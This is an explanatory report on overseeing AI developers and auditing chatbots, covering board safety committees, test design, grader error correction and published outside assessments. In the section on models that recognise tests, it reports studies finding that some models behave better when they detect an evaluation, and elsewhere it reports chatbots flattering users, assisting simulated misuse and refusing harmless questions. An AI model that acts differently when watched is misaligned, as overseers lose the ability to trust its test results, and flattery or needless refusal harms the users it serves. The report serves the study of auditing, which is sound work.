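The members of OpenAI's safety committee have other jobs, and the critics found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. A large developer can run thousands of experiments between two committee meetings, so meeting more often would help only a little. The committee needs a few full-time specialists who work for it rather than for the company's managers. OpenAI's agreement with California already makes this possible, because the company must give the non-profit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the company and the non-profit disagree about what is reasonable, the non-profit's board decides.

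Directors also depend on what managers tell them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman did not tell her the truth when he said the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If a senior executive could be misled about a safety review, a part-time director could be too.

Employees can correct a manager's account only if they feel safe doing so. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the safety committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Because Korbak, Wang and Balesni are parties to the dispute, the committee should not simply accept their account. It could interview current staff in private or hire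 its own lawyer to do so.

Private meetings with outside auditors give directors another source of information. These meetings would have to be routine, because a director who asks for one only after a scandal signals distrust and may learn about the problem too late. An auditor can also be wrong, so the committee may need an adviser who can judge a technical dispute between the auditor and the company's researchers.

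A third worry is that directors owe duties to shareholders, who may lose money if a model is released late. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that pressure for profits would test Anthropic's commitment once it went public. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter because it excludes profits altogether. But two directors who joined its boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and such ties could influence them even without a legal duty to shareholders.

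Shareholders can also have good reasons to want more oversight of safety. After the two 737 MAX crashes, some Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors. In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed their central claim to proceed, noting that no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee had not taken on that job. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case. An AI developer's directors would be unwise to assume that a good audit committee is enough to oversee safety.

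Publishing the board's responses would make all of these problems easier to spot. Each year, OpenAI's committee could disclose how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long, and how many of the auditors' serious findings remained unresolved. Publishing these numbers would not reveal trade secrets or help anyone attack a model.

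## How can an assessment of a conversational system be made credible?

If an auditor reports that a crisis chatbot fails too often, its maker will probably dispute the tests, perhaps by arguing that the messages were unrealistic, the grader was too strict or the version tested was out of date. A favourable result must withstand the same objections, so the auditor should decide how to run and grade the tests before the first test conversation.

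### Why dialogue is hard to test

A chatbot's replies are partly random, so it may offer a distressed user a crisis line in one conversation and omit it in the next, even if the user writes the same thing. Users also differ. A teenager who jokes about dying poses a different problem from an adult who asks directly for help.

Harm can also build up over many messages. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another AI model playing a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. Two versions of ChatGPT suggested outside help about equally often overall. The older version did so most around the fourth turn and less afterwards, while the newer one did so more as the conversation went on. A five-turn test would have favoured the older version, and an average over all 20 turns would have hidden this difference in timing.

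Even a careful assessment may become outdated. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 tests of one model with a benchmark's August results for the same 14 opening messages. In August, the model's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by about ten to one. By October the balance had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

### The claim and the definition of a failure

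The auditor starts with a claim that a test could prove wrong, such as that the chatbot gives the number of a working crisis line in at least 99 of 100 crisis conversations. This still doesn't settle whether the chatbot passes if it gives the number only after 15 messages, or if it adds that nobody there will understand. The auditor should write down how to judge such cases, with examples, and have two people apply these rules to some trial conversations. If they often disagree, the auditor should revise the rules.

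A precise scoring rule can still measure the wrong thing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers served by an AI agent in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The benchmark's automatic rule passed a conversation if the company's database ended up in the expected state. The participants considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The rule could not detect, for instance, when the agent had correctly refused a request that company policy did not allow.

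### Users and topics

An auditor who can read the company's logs can draw test topics from real crisis conversations, in proportion to how often they occur, but small groups need extra tests. Suppose that 10% of these conversations are in Spanish and the rest are in English, and that the chatbot fails 1% of English tests and 20% of Spanish ones. If the auditor ran 500 tests in each language, the simple average failure rate would be 10.5%, but the rate weighted by each language's share of conversations would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The auditor should also publish the Spanish failure rate, because readers can't tell from the overall rate how much higher it is.

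Outsiders who don't have access to a system's logs can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT models. It is a poor source for studying harm that builds slowly over a conversation. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that about 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two messages from the user.

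### Real or simulated users?

People in crisis should not have to be test subjects, and paying volunteers to hold thousands of conversations is expensive. Auditors therefore often have an AI model play the user. This method is fast and easy to repeat, but simulated users tend to be easier to serve than real ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested an agent on the same tasks with human customers and with 31 simulators playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. Simulators also volunteered more details at once and complained less about mistakes. An auditor who relied on simulators would probably overstate how well a product serves the public.

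Some simulators also object in different situations than real users do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's, and had a GPT model write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulator pushed back after 27.1% of both. It objected mostly when the assistant was factually wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the belief the simulator was meant to hold. With this simulator, a test of whether a chatbot gives in to stubborn users would largely measure whether it accepts factual corrections.

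Two Claude models came much closer to real users in how they distinguished challenges from endorsements, though they pushed back far too often overall. AI models did all the labelling in Huang's study, and one of two alternative graders found almost no gap between the GPT simulator and real users. The result is a reason to check each simulator rather than assume they all share this fault.

Simulated users may also stay in conversations that a person would leave. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the simulated customer in a widely used benchmark cannot give up on its goal. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user kept chatting with ChatGPT while it called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at hospital. A test like this cannot detect whether the chatbot's manner makes people close the app before they see the crisis line.

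Better instructions have not solved these problems. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Huang found that showing the GPT simulator real users' replies did not make it respond to challenges as those users did. Telling it to use only the knowledge the user had shown helped, but it still disputed challenges it considered wrong.

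Training a simulator on real conversations may work better. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings of 909 tutoring and writing conversations matched people's ratings better than those of simulators given only instructions. But the four specially trained simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study resembled people less than the best general-purpose models did. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review of such research, also cites a study in which simulators imitated some demographic groups and dialects better than others.

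Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. For the crisis chatbot, clinicians or trained actors could play the users in this smaller set. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) adds checks of whether simulated conversations as a whole follow the same patterns as real ones and whether each simulated user keeps to its assigned goals and personality.

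### Models that recognise tests

If a chatbot behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two kinds apart. Given one random record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 76% of the time and the best model 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

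A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or change its behaviour, but there is evidence that some do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. OpenAI also acknowledges that such awareness has influenced the results of some tests of its own and other developers' models. The true failure rate may therefore be higher than the measured one.

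Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. In all six, internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test. A model's remarks about being tested can also make a test unusable. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model because it made such remarks too often.

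Models recognise tests partly by their format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied format and context separately, and the best open model's score for recognising tests fell to 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Auditors should therefore avoid exam-style questions and tidy instructions that no user would write. They can also measure how recognisable their tests are, as Li and colleagues recommend, and publish the result. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute compared its test scenarios with records of its staff using an AI coding tool.

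The remedy with the best evidence is to start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at OpenAI. They took conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They also asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. For the regenerated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

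The method also helped predict how models would behave after release. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts covered some of the same types, and on those the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests. But one forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and overall the forecasts were no better than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would be as frequent as in the previous model. Williams and colleagues had recorded beforehand that they expected the forecasts to do better than this, and they reported that the forecasts had not, which makes their favourable results easier to believe.

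Outsiders can apply the method to WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll, also at OpenAI, regenerated about 100,000 of its replies with each of five models and compared the failure rates with those in private ChatGPT data. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and by far more for failures involving tools and long tasks. An outside auditor could therefore use the method to learn whether a chatbot's failure rate is closer to one in 100 or one in 10,000, but not to show that it meets a 99% target. Because the method replaces only one reply, it also cannot show how a user and a new model would influence each other over 20 turns.

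### The product and the model behind it

Automated tests usually go through a developer interface, or API, which lets a program send thousands of messages. The public uses an app, where the company may add instructions, filters and memory. OpenAI's documentation presented two API models as matching those in ChatGPT. Yet Kirgis and colleagues found that the older model showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while the newer one showed slightly less through the API. They held only 14 conversations for each combination of model and access method, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but auditors cannot assume that API tests will overstate the harm users encounter in the app.

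A sensible compromise is to run most tests through the API and repeat a random sample by hand in the app. If the results differ, the school should rely on those from the app, though the app's settings may still change after the audit.

The auditor also needs to know that the service runs the model it claims to run. A provider could save money by sending some requests to a smaller model or a compressed copy. Nobody could tell from a single answer, but statistical tests on many answers can detect the substitution.

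*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes one such test. For each prompt, the auditor generates, say, 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model and gets one answer from the service. The auditor ranks all 101 answers by a score calculated with the trusted copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land in any position. If its answers keep landing near one end, the service is probably running something else. The test detected compressed copies as well as different models, and did better than two older methods when the provider used a substitute model for only some answers.

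An honest provider can fail such a test because it uses slightly different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for this. Honest changes, such as making the model's word choices more random, tend to shift all its answers together, while a substitute model produces some answers that are still unusual after the auditor adjusts for that shift. The auditor counts these answers and compares the total with the trusted copy's total under a range of honest settings. Some rival tests, once they allow for the same settings, cannot detect a substitution that affects only about 20 of 200 answers.

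Both tests require a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can run only if the weights are public. For a closed model, the provider would have to give the auditor controlled access to a copy. The auditor should also send the requests from ordinary accounts, so that the provider cannot give auditors the right model and everyone else a cheaper one. Neither test shows whether the app's filters are switched on.

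### How many conversations are enough?

If a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of independent conversations gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, with about 95% confidence. The limit is about 3% for 100 conversations and 0.3% for 1,000.

For a service with 10 million similar conversations a day, an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate still allows about 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero.

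The limit is higher if the conversations are not independent. An auditor might write 20 scenarios and run each one 50 times. A scenario that confuses the chatbot once will probably confuse it again, so the fiftieth run adds less information than the first run of a new scenario. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the **design effect**:

**design effect = 1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation**

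With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 conversations therefore provide about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 170 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same arithmetic to auditing tools that share blind spots.

| Invented test, no failures | Worth in independent conversations | 95% upper limit | Failures a day it allows |
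|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios, one run each | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 200 scenarios, 5 runs each | 714 | 0.4% | 42,000 |
| 20 scenarios, 50 runs each | 170 | 1.8% | 180,000 |

More runs of the same 20 scenarios would hardly help, because at this correlation they can never provide more information than 200 independent conversations. Some repetition is still useful because it shows how much the chatbot's answers vary. If a test produces no failures, the auditor cannot estimate the correlation from it and has to rely on earlier tests or a cautious assumption.

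Auditors have to look for very rare failures deliberately, with red-teaming or by testing many more of the situations most likely to cause them. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. A system that has 10 million conversations a day would still fail this way 300 times a day. Williams and colleagues accept that their method would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations.

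### Grading the answers

Graders should not know which product or version produced a conversation, or how other graders scored it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of suicide-related conversations, followed this rule when checking its AI grader. A member of the research team coded 111 replies without seeing the AI's codes or the names of the chatbots. The researchers then dropped every measure on which the human and AI codes did not agree well enough. One was whether the chatbot had accepted a user's wish to talk only to it, which matters a great deal in a crisis.

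The usual measure of agreement between graders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. If two graders each flag three of 100 conversations but never the same one, they agree on 94, yet their kappa is slightly below zero because they agree on none of the failures. Similarly, in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure, but nearly every conversation had received the top score and kappa was −0.01. Readers may therefore learn little about how well graders recognise failures from a report that gives only the percentage of agreement.

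AI graders often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but that can be a low standard. For conversations about conflict resolution and project management, *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 between two human experts, and similar ones between the AI and the experts. Kirgis and colleagues found that the type of behaviour mattered:

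| Behaviour | Kappa between two people | Kappa between each person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting outside help | 0.73 | 0.77 and 0.74 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 0.48 | 0.38 and 0.42 |
| Giving harmful advice | 0.13 | 0.20 and 0.20 |

A reported rate of crisis referrals could therefore be fairly reliable, while a rate of "harmful advice" would depend heavily on who graded the responses. Defining "harmful advice" more narrowly and giving graders more training would probably make that rate more reliable.

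AI graders can also be lenient or miss most of the problems. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more worth using again and much more human-like than the people who had dealt with it did. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader for a commercial service recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An auditor who knows how often a grader is wrong can correct its results with a formula that epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula for AI graders. The formula uses the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and specificity (the share of acceptable conversations it passes), both of which the auditor estimates from a sample that people have graded carefully.

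As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the flagged conversations are a mixture of real failures and false alarms. Solving for the real failures gives:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a grader flags 4% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 (these figures are also invented). The corrected failure rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.6%. About 256 of every 10,000 conversations would be real failures. The grader would flag 205 of them, along with 195 acceptable conversations, so nearly half its flags would be wrong.

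*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that small errors in specificity matter a lot when failures are rare. The corrected rate would be 1.3% if the true specificity were 0.97, and 3.8% if it were 0.99. If the auditor had estimated specificity from 200 acceptable conversations with four false alarms, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. At 5%, false alarms alone could account for every flag. The auditor would need a larger sample, or could have people check every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest.

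*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to report this uncertainty. Its AI grader judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. The study repeatedly resampled the grader's error rates, along with whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. Someone auditing a chatbot could resample whole scenarios in the same way.

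*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor, and that using the same error rates for several models assumes the grader makes the same mistakes on each. The correction also cannot make up for missed failures when the grader flags nothing. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags none of 1,000 independent conversations, the upper limit on the real failure rate is about 0.4%, compared with 0.3% for a grader that misses nothing. With a sensitivity of 0.20, the limit is 1.5%, and the test provides no evidence about any type of failure the grader cannot recognise.

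### Records and factual corrections

The auditor should record the date of every conversation, the model's name, the type of account, the country, and whether the test used the app or the API. The auditor should also record the versions and instructions of the simulated user and the AI grader, because a change in either can be mistaken for a change in the chatbot. Repeating a small, fixed set of conversations at the start and end of the audit can reveal an unannounced update. The auditor can include the main details in an audit card.

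Before publication, the company should have a fixed period to point out factual errors. It might show that the auditor tested a version the company had already withdrawn, or that a crisis line marked as disconnected was only busy. The auditor can check such claims against the records and regrade the affected conversations under the original rules. If the company thinks the rules were too strict, it should say so in its published response, since changing them after seeing the results would undermine the test.

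### A checklist for readers

- Does the report state one testable claim, and did the auditor define a failure before testing?
- Do the test users resemble the people you care about, in age, language and length of conversation?
- If an AI played the users, did people repeat some of the tests, and did the conclusion hold?
- Did the auditor test the app itself, on named dates, and check that the public gets the same model?
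- How many different scenarios were there, not just how many conversations?
- What is the highest failure rate the results allow, and how many people a day would that affect?
- How often does the grader miss failures or raise false alarms, and did the auditor correct for this?
- Could the model have recognised the test, and did anyone measure whether it could?
- What did the company ask the auditor to change?

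## What have outside assessments of chatbots found?

Since 2025, broadcasters, a benchmarking firm, a children's non-profit, health researchers and rival developers have published tests of leading chatbots. Some findings were outdated within months, but others have appeared again in newer models.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to run one of the largest tests. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. Search Engine Journal reports that the broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using 30 shared questions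 and some local ones. They used the free versions of the chatbots, as most people do.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to an EBU press release (2025). Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. 20% of answers had major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated news.

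Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The EBU and BBC found sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three products. If each product supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs.

Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU also campaigns for stricter rules. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU demands enforceable accountability from AI companies, and cites the 45% figure more than a year after the tests. Many broadcasters had also lifted the blocks that normally keep chatbots off their websites, so the test conditions differed from ordinary use. Reuters asked the companies to comment, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort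 news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

A smaller test of newer products had more favourable results. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

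A chatbot can reject a false story and cite poor sources for something else, so this result does not overturn the EBU's. A month earlier, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported such a sourcing problem.

### How often models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models admit when they can't answer a question. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm asks each model 3,000 private questions on subjects such as law, health and software. It asks each question once, and the model cannot search the web.

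The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)**

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's model answers 58% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 11%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Of 3,000 questions, the model got 1,740 right and did not answer the other 1,260 correctly. It gave wrong answers to about 139 of those 1,260, or under 5% of all the questions.

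The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The figures marked "about" below are calculated using this score.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | About 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | About 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
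| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses wrongly on more than half the questions it cannot answer correctly, but it knows so much that it gives fewer wrong answers overall than Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that it guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Only Fable 5.2 was more accurate, so Astra probably answered between 12% and 21% of all questions wrongly. Mistaking the 59% for a share of all questions would exaggerate the problem roughly threefold or more.

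The best model depends on the use. In crisis referrals, giving a distressed user an invented phone number is worse than admitting to having none, so how often a model guesses matters a great deal. For a user who can easily check the answers, a model that gives more correct answers may be worth the extra errors.

The test is a poor guide to how often people get wrong facts from an app that can search the web. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of what a model can recall without tools. The rate also depends on the settings, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort. Artificial Analysis doesn't build a leading model, but it launched a different benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind in November 2026. It also tested both Gemini 4 models while Google was offering them only to selected users. Its articles on the results include no replies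 from the developers.

### Chatbots for young people

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents, tested two versions of Gemini in 2025, one for children under 13 and one for teenagers. In September it rated both "high risk". It found that both versions could still give young people unsafe mental health advice and unsuitable material about sex and drugs. It concluded that they were essentially the adult product with extra safety features.

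Google told TechCrunch that it had specific protections for users under 18. It admitted that some replies had not worked as intended and said it had added safeguards. It also suspected that the testers had used features unavailable to under-18s, but could not check because it had not seen their questions. Google and the non-profit could probably have settled this if the non-profit had shared a record of each conversation before publication.

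In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford University laboratory published a second assessment, which examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. They judged all four unsafe for this purpose. The chatbots had become better at answering explicit statements about suicide or self-harm, but they often missed warning signs spread over a long conversation. These assessments rely heavily on examples and expert judgement, so they can show that a failure occurs but not how often.

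Common Sense Media has had a partnership with OpenAI since 2024, in addition to their joint ballot measure. The partnership is relevant to its rating of Google's product but doesn't make that rating wrong. Common Sense Media also judged ChatGPT unsafe.

### Questions about suicide

Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and several universities published a more controlled test in August 2025, funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies, and recorded whether each reply answered the question directly or did something else, such as refusing or suggesting a helpline.

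None of the chatbots directly answered any of the highest-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. But Gemini also tended to refuse harmless questions, including requests for basic statistics, so its low figure partly reflects general caution. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it would review the study.

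The 9,000 replies came from only 30 questions, so they provide less evidence than they seem to. McBain and colleagues also asked each question separately, so the test could not detect failures that develop over a long conversation. They measured whether the chatbots answered but did not assess whether the answers helped.

### Two developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published the results in August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies relaxed some safeguards around the models so that filters would not interrupt the tests.

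In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. The OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini answered more but also made more mistakes. Artificial Analysis measures the same trade-off.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons. All the models except o3 sometimes flattered users or went along with their mistaken beliefs. OpenAI replied that GPT-5, which it had released by then, flattered users less, invented fewer facts and was better at resisting misuse.

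Each company had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's models, but also a reason to be polite, since its rival was about to publish too. Anthropic's praise for o3 is therefore more convincing than praise from OpenAI would have been. But each company wrote its tests with its own models in mind, and Anthropic warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Many of the scenarios were deliberately extreme, so the results do not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter the same behaviour.

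### How the assessments compare

| Assessment | Independence | Access | Realism | Repeatability | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news | Broadcasters compete with chatbots | Free public versions | Good for news questions, though broadcasters had lifted blocks | Shared questions, but the products keep changing | Results, methods and a list of error types |
| Artificial Analysis, guessing | Builds no leading model, but works with developers | Models without web search, some before general release | Low for people who use apps | High, with a public set of sample questions | Formula and methods; main questions private |
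| Common Sense Media, young people | Non-profit with an OpenAI partnership | Products for under-18s | High, especially in long conversations | Low, because ratings depend on judgement | Ratings and examples; Google had not seen the questions |
| McBain and colleagues, suicide | Researchers with public funding | Replies only | Low, with one question at a time | High, with 100 runs per question | Journal article |
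| OpenAI and Anthropic, safety | Direct competitors | Developer access, with some safeguards relaxed | Low, with many extreme scenarios | Partial, since each used its own tests | Separate reports by both companies |

None of the five assessments was a full audit. The EBU had criteria and plenty of evidence, but it set no pass-or-fail standard for chatbots. Artificial Analysis, McBain and colleagues, and the two developers measured behaviour without formally judging whether a product was acceptable. Common Sense Media came closest because it issued ratings, but readers cannot tell from its examples whether it had enough evidence for them. None of the assessors examined the complaints a company had received or a representative sample of its real conversations, so they could not have verified a claim about crisis referrals in the service the public uses.

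### What has gone out of date

Company rankings have been the least durable findings. Gemini was the worst of the four products in the EBU's test, yet in October 2026 two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis had measured. The two tests covered different skills, citing news and admitting ignorance, so doing well at one is not a good reason for a school to choose a chatbot for the other.

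Artificial Analysis' first results are also out of date. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the test launched. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gave more than six right answers for each wrong one. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced some of the questions in the meantime, but this lowered scores by only about two points on average, so it does not explain the improvement.

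The exact percentages in the 2025 studies of news and suicide describe products that the companies have since replaced or updated, so they can't be taken as current failure rates. The EBU hoped to repeat its study regularly, but the Advanced Television article in July 2026 still relied on the first international round.

Leading Anthropic and OpenAI models still guess on about half or more of the questions they cannot answer correctly. Poor sourcing has probably persisted too, though the evidence from 2026 is thin. The evidence on long conversations is mixed. Common Sense Media found that chatbots missed signs of distress as a conversation went on, but Kirgis and colleagues found that the newer of two ChatGPT versions suggested outside help more often in later messages.

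### Did the companies fix the problems?

Google is the clearest example of a company saying it changed a product after one of these assessments. No one has published a retest using Common Sense Media's original questions, so outsiders cannot confirm that the new safeguards worked. The November assessment still found Gemini unsafe for teenagers' mental health support, but it covered a narrower subject.

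The BBC's retest is more informative. According to ASIS International, a BBC study in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, and the figure fell to 37% in the later study. The 37% must refer to the BBC's part of the later study, since the overall figure was 45%. The companies may have responded to the BBC's criticism, or their models may have improved anyway.

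In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%.

In October 2025, Anthropic did something close to a retest of OpenAI's models when it released Petri, an automated testing tool, and used it on 14 models from several developers. GPT-5 did almost as well as Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That result supports OpenAI's claim of progress, but the scenarios differed from the summer's, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

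Artificial Analysis provides the longest series of repeated tests. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate fell to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, then rose to 11% for Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. On the revised questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59%. The sampling error on each figure is probably about three or four points, so the increase is likely real.

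None of these cases is as clear as Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 retest of face-analysis systems. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra lost some of the improvement that GPT-6 Astra had made only two months earlier, which is a reason to keep testing even after a good result.
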